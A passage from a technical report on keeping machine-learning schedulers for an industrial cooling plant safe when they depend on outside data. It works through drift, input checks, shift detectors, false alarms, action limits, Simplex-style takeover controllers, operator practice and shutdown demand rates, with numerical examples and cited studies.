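However, limits on the model's parameters can be misleading. A seemingly small reduction in the slope, from 150 to 140, lowers the prediction at 34 °C by 340 kW. It is safer to limit how much the predictions may change at a range of temperatures, including some hotter than any on record. This also works for a neural network, whose individual weights mean little to an engineer. The plan also needs a limit on the total change across releases, because four releases that each lower the prediction by 50 kW would use up the whole reserve. The same limits can apply to a model that learns continuously.

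### The risk of leaving a model alone

A plant could avoid all these problems by never changing its model, but the model would gradually become outdated. Suppose small additions to the plant raise its cooling load by 60 kW a year. If the model stayed the same, the added load would use up the reserve in three years and four months, far less than the usual service life of OT equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC list this kind of drift among the risks of AI in OT, and advise operators to keep refining models with new data and to check them in simulation before use.

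How often to retrain depends on how fast the model's error grows and how likely an update is to introduce a fault. With the error growing by 60 kW a year, monthly retraining corrects only 5 kW each time. If each release has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, twelve releases a year have about a 22% chance of including at least one. Yearly retraining keeps the risk at 2% but lets the error grow to 60 kW, which is less than a third of the reserve.

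There are few measurements of how quickly models in real plants lose accuracy when they aren't updated, but the French electricity forecasts from 2019 and 2020 give some idea. Updating the model after every observation made little difference before lockdown but cut the average error by about a quarter in the first month of lockdown. A plant might therefore retrain once a year, before the hot season, and otherwise only after a known event such as a new reactor or a change of weather provider.

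## Checking outside data before the model uses them

An input gate is a program that tests each incoming value before the model receives it and holds back any value that fails. The cooling plant has no such program between the weather provider's file and its scheduler. Adding one is fairly cheap, but the errors that matter most at this plant are small and look like ordinary weather. (What the plant should run on after the gate rejects a value is a separate problem.)

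### Eight checks in order

The order of the checks matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. For example, a rate of change is meaningless if the timestamps or units are wrong.

| Check | A fault it catches | A fault that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and integrity of the sender | Somebody changes the forecast on its way to the plant | The provider makes a mistake, or somebody warms the thermometer |
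| 2. Format and units | A field is missing, or the file names the wrong unit | Times now mark the end of each hour instead of the beginning |
| 3. Timestamp | The file has stopped updating | An old reading carries a new timestamp |
| 4. Range | A Celsius feed contains 86 | A wind farm's forecast is wrongly zero |
| 5. Rate of change | The temperature drops from 24 °C to 0 °C in five minutes | A sensor drifts by a tenth of a degree a week |
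| 6. Local sensors and physics | The feed repeats 24 °C while the roof thermometer reads 30 °C | The forecast for this afternoon is wrong |
| 7. Second source | One provider makes an error | Both providers use the same faulty weather model |
| 8. Training data | The forecast is 34 °C and the hottest training day was 30 °C | The forecast is wrong but ordinary |

The first check typically uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature confirms who sent a number, but the number can still be wrong. The zero forecasts that disturbed the Australian grid came from the genuine provider, so a signature check would not have caught them.

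Weather services run similar checks on their own instruments. *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations* (Zahumenský, 2004), a proposal to the World Meteorological Organization, gives limits for these checks. Air temperature should be between −80 and +60 °C, differ by no more than 3 °C from the value a minute earlier, and vary by more than 0.1 °C over an hour. The dew point, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, should never be above the air temperature.

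A plant that copied these limits would miss many bad readings. If its temperature feed switched to Fahrenheit without changing the label, 30 °C would arrive as 86 and fail the range check, but 10 °C would arrive as 50 and pass. A false zero in July would also pass. Limits that suit the site and season, such as 5 to 42 °C in July, would reject both the 50 and the false zero.

The suspicious rise at the Paris airport in April 2026 was 5 °C in 12 minutes. If the temperature rose steadily, it rose about 0.4 °C a minute, far below the limit of 3 °C a minute. A limit of 1 °C per five minutes would have caught the rise, but a thunderstorm can also cool the air that fast. Zahumenský warns that a check may mark correct data as suspect in extreme weather.

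The test for a stuck reading takes an hour, which is too slow for this plant because its reserve covers only about 27 minutes of stale data when the temperature is rising fast. Comparing the reading with the roof thermometer would show a gap of more than 1 °C within that time.

After a jump, the gate can compare a new reading with either the previous reading or the last accepted one. For readings taken every ten seconds, Zahumenský uses the previous reading, even if it failed the check. So if temperature readings jump to a wrong level and stay there, only the first one fails. Comparing with the last accepted reading would avoid this, but the gate might then reject correct data for hours after a real jump.

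met.no's *NORDKLIM*, a report from a joint project of the Nordic weather services, separates checks on a single station from spatial checks, which compare several stations. A plant that buys one temperature for one place can only make the first kind, unless it owns a thermometer or pays for another feed.

Deliberately falsified data are harder to detect than any of these faults. Bulusu notes that attackers have produced false readings that statistically resemble expected noise, and concludes that no single defence covers every kind of fault.

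### The 2 °C correction at the gate

After the provider corrects its 2 °C fault, the forecast for a 30 °C afternoon changes from 32 °C to 30 °C, so the old model predicts 300 kW too little. The file still passes the gate's checks on signature, format and timestamp. It also passes the range check and the comparison with the training data, because 30 °C is within range and the training data contain plenty of forecasts of 30 °C. The check on changes from one hour to the next passes too, because every hour's forecast has dropped by the same amount.

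The roof thermometer can reveal the change, but an obvious rule, that the forecast and thermometer must agree to within 1 °C, would raise alarms at the wrong times. Before the correction they differed by 2 °C, so the gate would have raised an alarm every day while the plant was safe, and the alarms would have stopped on the day the danger began.

The rule should test whether the gap is the same as when the engineers fitted the model. The usual gap was 2 °C, so a gap of zero is a warning sign. Comparing the forecasts with those of a second provider that was always accurate gives the same warning, because the two now agree for the first time. A thermometer that always reads slightly high in the sun can also serve for this check, as long as the excess is steady.

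The gate can't compare the two o'clock forecast with the thermometer until two o'clock, though it can compare forecasts for earlier hours, including last night's. But a forecast can easily be 2 °C off on a single day, so one unusual difference is only weak evidence of a problem with the forecast data.

### Detecting a shift from many readings

A shift detector looks for a lasting change across many readings. One common type compares the distribution of recent values with that of older ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this in four steps:

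1. Take n values from the training period and m recent values.
2. For any temperature, find the fraction of each set that is at or below it.
3. Find the temperature at which the two fractions differ most, and call the difference D.
4. Raise an alarm if D is greater than 1.36 × √((n + m) ÷ (n × m)).

If nothing has changed and the values are independent, this gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

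Suppose the plant has training forecasts for 500 summer afternoons, with a standard deviation of 4 °C. After the correction, D should be about 0.20, because roughly 40% of the old forecasts and 60% of the new ones are at or below the temperature where the two distributions differ most. With 30 recent afternoons the limit is 0.26, so there is no alarm, but with 60 it drops to 0.19 and the alarm sounds, two months after the correction. A summer that really was 2 °C cooler would also set off the alarm.

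The other type of detector adds up small deviations until the total is too large to be chance. The best-known version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It works better here on the gap between forecast and thermometer than on the forecast itself, because the gap varies much less. Let the usual gap be 2 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Each day, the deviation y is the number of standard deviations by which the gap has fallen below its usual value. The running sum is

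C = max(0, previous C + y − 0.5),

and the alarm sounds when C passes 5. Subtracting 0.5 each day keeps the sum near zero while the deviations are only noise. A second sum, with the sign of y reversed, watches for gaps that are too large.

| Day | Gap between forecast and thermometer (°C) | Deviation, y | Running sum, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 (first day after the correction) | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
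| 4 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 5.6 (alarm) |

A fixed limit of three standard deviations would not have flagged any of these days. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings each method takes to raise an alarm, using these settings for the CUSUM.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Fixed limit | CUSUM |
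|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than the fixed limit and gives fewer false alarms, but the fixed limit detects large shifts slightly faster, so engineers often use both. If the provider announces an update, the plant can start the sum at 2.5 instead of zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of two standard deviations from 4.0 readings to 2.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

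Even so, the alarm in the example comes on the fourth afternoon after the correction, and the plant could have been about 100 kW short on all four afternoons. Comparing more often would help somewhat, but forecast errors in neighbouring hours tend to be similar, so 24 hourly gaps contain less information than 24 daily ones.

The settings also have to suit how often readings arrive. An average of 465 readings between false alarms means one every 15 months with daily readings, but one every 39 hours with readings every five minutes. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of medical risk models, tried three CUSUM thresholds in 48 test runs, and none of them detected the change in every run. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from runs with the same random seed, one of three used, so a team that had tried only the other two would have seen none. The study recommends no default threshold and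 advises users to decide how many false alarms they can accept, then set the threshold using normal data from their own site.

### Tracking the model's errors

Engineers can also monitor the model's output. Sculley and colleagues suggest watching prediction bias, the difference between the distribution of a model's predictions and that of the actual outcomes. The simplest way is to compare the average predicted load with the average measured load. After the provider's correction, the true bias is −300 kW. On days with a shortage, the bias calculated from chilled-water meter readings would be only −200 kW, which is still easy to notice.

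This check needs no second feed and doesn't depend on knowing the cause, so it would also reveal a new reactor. But Sculley and colleagues point out that a model would pass if it ignored its inputs and always predicted the average load, and they recommend calculating the bias separately for different conditions. Suppose the model is 25 kW too high on 90 ordinary days and 225 kW too low on 10 hot ones. The average bias is zero, but the bias on the hot days is larger than the reserve.

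Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested each approach on artificial data in which either the inputs or their relationship to the outcome changed halfway through. A detector that looked only at inputs found the input changes within 1,000 samples but missed every change in the relationship. DDM, one of the detectors that looked at errors, raised an alarm in 80% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Oda's own method, which tests both at once, detected all 30 changes. It raised no false alarms in 40 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

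It took 500 to 1,650 samples to do so. At one afternoon load a day, collecting 500 samples takes more than 16 months. Late outcomes add directly to the delay. When they arrived 1,000 samples late, detecting a changed relationship took 2,300 samples instead of 1,300.

Oda's method also labels each change, so that users retrain the model only when the relationship has changed. It would label both the provider's correction and a new heat source inside the plant as changes in the relationship, so staff would still need the thermometer to tell them apart.

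### A hundred false alarms for one real fault

Suppose the gate checks the feed every five minutes and has a 0.1% chance of rejecting good data each time. There are 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 checks in a year, so the plant gets about 105 false alarms, or two a week. If the feed has one real fault a year and the gate catches it, about one alarm in 106 is real.

More than 99% of the alarms would be false, and investigating the false ones at 20 minutes each would take 35 hours a year. Staff with other work will probably stop looking at alarms carefully well before the real fault occurs, and some may switch the check off. The false alarms are also likely to cluster in unusual weather, including the hot days when the forecast matters most to the plant.

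Making the check less sensitive also makes it more likely to miss real changes in the data. If the gap between forecast and thermometer is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the check must allow the gap to differ from its usual value by up to 3.3 °C to keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1%. After the 2 °C correction, about 10% of readings would exceed this limit. Widening the limit to 4.4 °C would reduce false alarms to one a year, but after the correction fewer than 1% of readings would exceed it.

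Adding more checks increases false alarms if any one check can raise the alarm. Eight independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would produce about 840 false alarms a year. Requiring two particular checks to fail together before raising the alarm reduces them. If the two checks are independent, the rate is 0.1% of 0.1%, or one false alarm in nine and a half years.

Real checks are seldom independent. A thunderstorm, for example, can trigger both the check for sudden jumps in temperature and the comparison with the forecast. If a tenth of one check's false alarms coincide with the other's, the plant gets about ten false alarms a year, still far fewer than from that check alone. But requiring both checks to fail also misses more faults. If two independent checks each catch 90% of faults, both will catch only 81% of them. The 2 °C correction passes every check except the comparison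 of gaps, so a plant with only a roof thermometer to compare against would never have a second failed check to confirm the first.

A sensible gate therefore requires confirmation for some checks but not others. An invalid signature or a temperature of 86 °C needs none. A jump in temperature can wait for a second check if the wait is much shorter than the 27 minutes the reserve lasts. Small, lasting errors have to be confirmed by repeating the same comparison over time, as a CUSUM does.

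### How well existing tools perform

Most published measurements come from business data. The most detailed recent test, *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026), compares tools that write data checks automatically. Amazon's Deequ and Google's TensorFlow Data Validation derive their checks from a sample of normal data. The researchers' own tool, PrismaDV, uses a language model that also reads the program that will use the data. The researchers tested 60 such programs, each on 25 deliberately damaged batches of data. The damage affected the program in 673 of the 1,500 cases and had no effect in the other 827.

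| Tool | False alarms in 827 harmless cases | Faults missed in 673 harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 (84%) | 113 (17%) |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 475 (57%) | 217 (32%) |
| GPT-5, asked once and given two examples | 636 (77%) | 59 (9%) |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 230 (28%) | 195 (29%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 (14%) | 305 (45%) |

The system with the fewest false alarms missed almost half of the harmful faults. Reading the program made it clearly easier to tell harmless damage from harmful damage, but no tool did well at both avoiding false alarms and catching harmful faults. Newer language models may do better. False-alarm rates would also be far lower on an ordinary day, because every batch in this test was damaged. A plant that checked a whole weather file could also get false alarms from errors in a column its model never uses, such as wind speed.

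Shift detectors, which test whether incoming data have changed, differ in how often they raise false alarms and how often they miss real shifts. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing changed. The population stability index, which sorts values into bins and compares the share in each, raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than two with 200. A plant that received 24 hourly forecasts a day would have far fewer than 200 records. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every sample size, and it detected large shifts on up to 90% of the days. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, raised equally few false alarms but detected almost none of the real shifts.

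Singh also concludes that a stricter threshold, meant to account for testing many inputs at once, greatly reduced false alarms. The detailed results don't support this, since they list identical counts with and without it.

Real faults are hard to study because few organisations record them. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) used 2,000 columns of data from Microsoft's production systems over 60 consecutive runs. The researchers found too few documented incidents to measure how many faults their system would catch, so they created errors to test it with. A plant with one real fault a year can do the same. For example, its engineers can replay last summer's data with 2 °C subtracted from every forecast after 1 July and count the days until the alarm goes off.

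### Versioned copies and records of what feeds each model

Sculley and colleagues suggest another way to deal with changes to a signal, which is to postpone them by using a fixed copy, called a versioned copy. The copy may become outdated, and someone has to maintain several versions.

The error from using a frozen copy of an online service while testing a new version is easy to estimate. Suppose the chiller manufacturer's service recalculates each machine's capacity as the machine wears, and the plant's total capacity falls by 15 kW a month. If testing takes four months, the frozen copy will overstate capacity by 60 kW at the end of the test, almost a third of the reserve. A faster review reduces this error but may be less thorough.

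The plant can't freeze a weather forecast in this way, because last month's forecast can't be used for today's weather. It can ask the provider to run its old and new methods side by side for a period. After the 2 °C correction, the old method would have kept the scheduler safe, and engineers could have seen the size of the change on the first day by comparing the two forecasts.

When a check fails, staff also need to know which models use the feed. Sculley and colleagues describe a Google tool in which engineers label every data source and input, so that a program can trace everything a model depends on. They also recommend passing warnings from a data source to the models that use it, and from a model to the users of its predictions. At the cooling plant, a warning about the weather feed would then reach the maintenance planner as well as the scheduler, provided somebody had recorded that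 the planner uses the predicted load.

Software can now produce part of this record. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) demonstrates a version of PrismaDV that links each check to the lines of code that rely on it and lets users correct the assumptions it finds. But reading the code can't reveal an assumption that exists only in a model's fitted numbers. The old cooling model works only if the forecast is 2 °C too warm, and the only sign of this is a constant of 1,700 where an engineer would expect 2,000. Engineers have to measure the usual gap between forecast and thermometer when they fit the model, and store it with that version of the model.

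## Limiting the harm when bad data get through

Some wrong data will pass every input check, and the scheduler will then run too few chillers. Whether that causes an accident depends on the equipment and people between the schedule and the reactors, and on how much time they have to respond.

Suppose the cooling plant's pipes and tanks hold 50 cubic metres of chilled water, normally at 7 °C, and the reactors start to overheat if the water gets warmer than 12 °C. Warming that much water by 1 °C takes about 210,000 kilojoules, and each kilowatt of shortage adds one kilojoule a second, so

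minutes per degree = 3,500 ÷ shortage in kW.

A shortage of 100 kW takes almost three hours to warm the water by 5 °C. The frozen temperature feed described earlier caused a shortage of 700 kW, which warms the water by the same amount in 25 minutes. The plant's standby chillers need ten of those minutes to reach full output. The table uses the 700 kW case.

| Layer | Information it needs | Time it has |
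|---|---|---|
| Action limits | The proposed schedule and the lowest acceptable capacity | Must act before the command reaches a chiller |
| Takeover by a simpler controller | The water temperature and the fastest it can rise | Must start the standby chillers at least 10 minutes before the water reaches 12 °C |
| Fallback schedule | The outdoor temperature from the roof thermometer, and which chillers can run | Must be ready at the moment of takeover |
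| Operators | An alarm, its likely cause, and how to start a chiller by hand | About 10 minutes to decide, if the alarm sounds at 8 °C |
| Independent shutdown | The reactor temperature from its own sensors | Seconds after a reactor reaches its limit |

### Action limits

An action limit bounds what a learned component can command, whatever data it receives. At the cooling plant, it could be a minimum chiller capacity for summer afternoons. A minimum of 5,800 kW would keep any shortfall at 30 °C to 700 kW or less, however wrong the forecast was.

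If the engineers set the minimum at 2,000 kW instead, it would be too low to help. Software that filled a gap in the feed with the yearly average temperature of 12 °C would schedule 4,000 kW, and the 2,500 kW shortage would bring the water to 12 °C in seven minutes, before a standby chiller could reach full output. A minimum based on the roof thermometer would waste less electricity on cool days than a fixed one and would still need no outside data.

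Even a well-chosen limit lets small errors through. After the weather provider's 2 °C correction, the plant schedules 6,400 kW, well above the minimum, for a load of 6,500 kW.

Developers can penalize bad actions during training or correct them after the model chooses them. Correction seems to work better. In a cooling study described in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), correction combined with training on examples of existing control led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties did. A common correction method replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can reduce efficiency, because the nearest permitted action may not be the best one. It recommends also testing each candidate controller on a simulated copy of the site before using it.

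### Google's cloud-controlled cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a model that recommended cooling settings for data centres, which operators then applied. The operators learned some useful practices, such as spreading the load over more machines, but said that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, in which a cloud model controlled the cooling directly at several data centres.

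Every five minutes, the cloud system received readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discarded low-confidence actions and checked its choice against safety limits the operators had defined. It then sent the chosen action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

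Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including the exclusion of uncertain actions and the two-stage check. Software also monitored the system continuously. If the system broke a limit, the software moved it gradually to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes. The cloud and the site communicated constantly, conventional rules on site served as a backup, and operators could end AI control at any time.

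The on-site check still works if there is a fault in the cloud or in the connection from it. But it tests the action rather than the data behind it, so it could allow a mistake that is within every limit, such as switching off a chiller on a hot afternoon. The two checks could also share an error if engineers copied both sets of limits from the same data sheet.

When direct control began, cooling was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline, measured by electricity used per unit of cooling. Nine months later the improvement was about 30%. Gamble and Gao credit the extra training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over about the same period. They had deliberately limited the system to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. Good results within a narrow range are little evidence of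 how safe a wider one would be.

This is Google's own account, and it includes no side-by-side comparison with the old rules. Google doesn't report how often the safeguards acted or whether any failed, so the account is better evidence of how to combine these layers than of how well they work. Google owned the cloud and the data centres, so it had more control over changes to the service than a plant that buys it from a vendor has.

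### Later trials and deployments

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed later account of the method, adapted to chillers at two sites outside Google. One site was a university and the other was a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and conventional rules from the building-controls company Trane ran on alternate days. The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other.

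Savings at one site grew during the trial, as they had at Google. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data may have helped, but software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for improvement may have helped too. Factors other than more data could also explain some of Google's rise in savings from 12% to 30%.

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions, which the software could guarantee, and 24 on future sensor readings, which it could only predict. Ten neural networks made each prediction. For an upper limit, the controller kept an action only if

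average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit.

Suppose the networks at the cooling plant predict that one schedule will bring the water to 11.0 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. These add up to 11.5 °C, so the schedule is acceptable. Another schedule has a lower average prediction, 10.8 °C, but a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. Its total is 12.3 °C, so the controller rejects it.

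This rule protects well against unfamiliar conditions, in which the networks' outputs tend to differ. It probably gives little protection against a false forecast of 28 °C, because all ten networks receive the same ordinary-looking number and are likely to produce similar wrong outputs.

The limits on the learned controller also caused problems. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and control then returned to Trane's rules. At other times, the engineers noticed that the limits prevented the learned controller from taking sensible actions that were being taken under Trane's rules. Facility managers could easily judge a particular situation, but had never had to write down every limit in advance.

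One limit stopped the chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. At the cooling plant, such a limit could turn a brief data fault into a long cooling shortage. If a false forecast switched off a chiller at one o'clock, the chiller might have to stay off until three. The plant would have to exempt emergency starts from the limit or keep another chiller on standby.

The learned controller also compensated for faulty sensors. The water leaving the plant had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), but the chillers' own sensors read 2 °F too high compared with the main sensor. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy. But if a technician recalibrated the chillers' sensors, the water would be 2 °F too warm until the controller adapted. The limits on the settings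 at one site, 40 to 52 °F, would not prevent this.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane trials as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. More recent systems have reportedly achieved similar or larger savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from a learned controller in a working data centre. The system closest to the cooling plant is software from Penn State that uses live weather and electricity prices and has the equipment's operating ranges built in as limits. Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%* reports on this software, which was tested in a simulation of a data centre in Houston. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may not indicate what another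 site would save.

### Taking over from the learned component

A second controller can take over when the plant gets close to danger. The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to test new controllers on hazardous equipment and update them while the equipment was running. In Simplex, a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the equipment. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a monitor triggers the switch.

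Waiting until the plant breaks a limit would be too late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits. At the cooling plant, water at 11 °C is within the limit, but in a 700 kW shortage it is no longer recoverable, because it will warm by another 2 °C while the standby chillers start. If the monitor checks every five minutes, the water can also warm by 1 °C between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch at

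12 − 2 − 1 = 9 °C.

With a check every minute, the takeover could wait until the water reached 9.8 °C. The calculation uses the worst cooling shortage that the action limits allow, so a looser limit would force an earlier takeover. With a shortage of 2,500 kW, the water would warm by about 7 °C in ten minutes, and a switching temperature even slightly above the normal 7 °C would be too high.

The monitor checks the water itself, so it doesn't need to identify the faulty feed. That is a large advantage over a fallback that starts only when data are missing. The Australian grid operator had such a fallback, and the false forecasts of zero didn't trigger it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers also don't have to verify the simple controller again each time a vendor updates the learned one. The paper still advises having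 some confidence in the learned controller.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a real case in which an automatic system took over from the main controller, a student pilot. In May 2016, he fainted in a sharp turn, and his F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The guarantee depends on the monitor and the simple controller working properly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both must run in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system they share could remove the protection. The cooling plant should therefore not run them on the scheduler's server. The guarantee depends just as much on the accuracy of the monitor's sensor. If the water thermometer reads 2 °C too low, the monitor switches at a true temperature of 11 °C, and the water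 reaches at least 13 °C.

### Fallbacks that share a feed and switches that are too abrupt

A fallback helps little if it depends on the data that caused the problem. Suppose the plant's engineers replace the learned scheduler with the written formula, 2,000 + 150T, but T still comes from the online forecast. A forecast stuck at 24 °C on a 30 °C afternoon would then cause the same 700 kW shortage. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) states that duplicates of a system can share its faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this risk.

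The roof thermometer provides independent data, but only about the present. If the large chillers take 40 minutes to reach full output and the load could rise by 300 kW in that time, the fallback would have to keep at least 300 kW of spare capacity running, instead of the normal 200 kW. This makes it less efficient than using a good forecast, which is acceptable for a mode that the plant seldom uses.

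Switching can itself cause problems. If the monitor hands control back as soon as the water drops below 9 °C, the scheduler may still have the false forecast and stop the extra chiller. The water warms, the monitor takes over again, and the cycle repeats. Hobbs and colleagues call this rapid switching "chatter" and note that it can wear out equipment. Bulusu warns more generally that a sudden change of mode can make a stable system unstable.

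One remedy is to latch the takeover, so the simple controller stays active until a separate condition is met, such as an engineer confirming that the feed is working. In the Trane trials, staff had to flip a switch to restore AI control after a manual shutdown. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' outputs instead. That would smooth the transition, but a mixture of a safe and an unsafe command isn't necessarily safe. If the scheduler's command is 5,800 kW and the fallback's is 6,800 kW, an equal mixture gives 6,300 kW, which is 200 kW too little for a 6,500 kW load.

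Another approach is a safety filter, which changes each command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues say that such filters can eliminate chatter, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) lists chatter as one of their drawbacks. Whether chatter occurs may depend on the filter. Jäger and colleagues also note that Simplex can be too cautious, since the learned controller is allowed to operate only where engineers have certified that the backup can recover. They propose choosing among several backups according to conditions, which allows a larger operating range.

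### Operators who are out of practice

In a 700 kW shortage, the water takes 20 minutes to warm from 8 °C to 12 °C. The standby chillers take ten minutes to start up, so an operator has ten minutes to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and switch them on. An alarm that showed the forecast of 24 °C beside the roof temperature of 30 °C would save some of that time. If the operator has to call the vendor first, waiting in a queue could take all ten minutes.

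Automation can lead to the loss of manual skills that CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about because it takes away operators' practice. At Google, carrying out the model's recommendations was tedious, but it kept operators regularly adjusting the cooling themselves. If a learned controller hands back control twice a year and a plant has five shift crews, each crew deals with a handover about once every two and a half years. That handover may well come on a very hot day or during some other unusual event, when the job is hardest.

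A plant could keep its fallback and staff ready by switching to the fallback on a schedule, much as the Trane trials alternated controllers to compare them. Using the fallback for one ordinary day a month would give each of the five crews two or three practice sessions a year and reduce the energy savings by about 3%. Operators could also practise on a simulator, including on faults that would be too dangerous to create in the real plant.

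It is unclear how much skill operators lose at plants like this. Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report how well staff managed after a handover. Operators' attitudes are better documented. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of data-centre respondents who trusted AI to make decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. Some distrust is useful if it makes people check the system, but it can also make them switch off a safeguard. In a study of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

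### More demands on the same shutdown

If the other layers fail, the reactors' independent shutdown stops the chemical feed. Engineers call each occasion on which it has to act a demand. As Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level* explains, the accident rate for a shutdown that acts only occasionally is

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

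Suppose the shutdown fails once in 100 demands, and bad data raise the number of demands from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. The table shows this case and two variations.

| Situation | Demands per year | Accidents per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bad data | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| With the bad data | 0.5 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| The takeover controller prevents nine in ten of the extra demands | 0.14 | 0.0014 | About 700 years |
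| The shutdown fails in one in ten of the extra demands | 0.5 | 0.041 | About 24 years |

Accidents become five times as frequent, although the shutdown is as reliable as before. To keep the old accident rate, the plant would need a shutdown that failed only once in 500 demands. NTNU and SINTEF, two Norwegian research institutions, likewise find that the permitted probability of failure must fall as demands increase.

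The first three rows apply only if the shutdown fails independently, meaning that it is no more likely to fail when bad data cause the demand than at any other time. The last row shows what can happen otherwise. For example, one wrong data sheet might have affected both the schedule and the shutdown, or a technician might have bypassed the shutdown after several false trips caused by the same faulty feed. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, recommends different technologies, independent utilities and physical separation to reduce such shared failures.

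The third row assumes that the takeover controller stops nine in ten of the extra demands. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses the same figure, one failure in ten, for an ordinary control system in rough calculations. If the takeover controller relied on the false forecast, the calculation should not count on it to stop any of the extra demands.

The formula also applies only when demands are infrequent. According to HSE, the usual equations for a shutdown's probability of failure hold only if demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as full tests. At 0.5 demands a year, the plant would have to fully test the shutdown at least once every four years for the equations to apply. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, found that the standard formulas become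 far too pessimistic as demands get more frequent. One likely reason is that each demand also acts as a test.

The calculation gives the operator a reason to care about a scheduler that has no safety rating. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems* says that failures of a control system should not place more demands on the protective equipment than its designers anticipated. Applying this to the cooling plant means estimating how often bad data will cause a serious shortage, which is much harder than finding the failure rate of a valve.

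### What caution costs

At the cooling plant, an unnecessary fallback mostly wastes electricity. If the learned controller saves 13% and the plant uses the fallback on 18 days a year, the saving drops to about 12.4%. The hottest days would be a sensible choice for the fallback, because errors are most dangerous then. In the Trane trials, the learned controller's percentage savings were also smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines were already running close to full capacity.

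Caution has greater drawbacks when a false takeover is dangerous or disruptive. The designers of the F-16 system ranked avoiding harm first and avoiding interference second, ahead of preventing collisions. They set it to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. A chemical plant can act much earlier if the only consequence is extra cooling. It should be slower to shut down the reactors because of a suspicious forecast alone, since a shutdown stops production.

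Operators may also trade a safety improvement for efficiency. Phaidra (2026) reports that its learned controller for liquid-cooled computers responds to their power use within 10 seconds, while conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms, which takes three to five minutes. In live tests, the learned controller reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80%. The company says data centres can therefore use warmer cooling water, which saves energy. But conventional controllers may have to take over if the learned one fails, and the cooler water gave them time to respond.

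The cooling plant could make the same trade by raising its normal water temperature from 7 °C to 9 °C. In a 700 kW shortage, the water would then reach 12 °C in 15 minutes instead of 25. Because the standby chillers need 10 minutes to start, the monitor and the operators would have 5 minutes to act instead of 15.

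## Showing that a connected system is still safe

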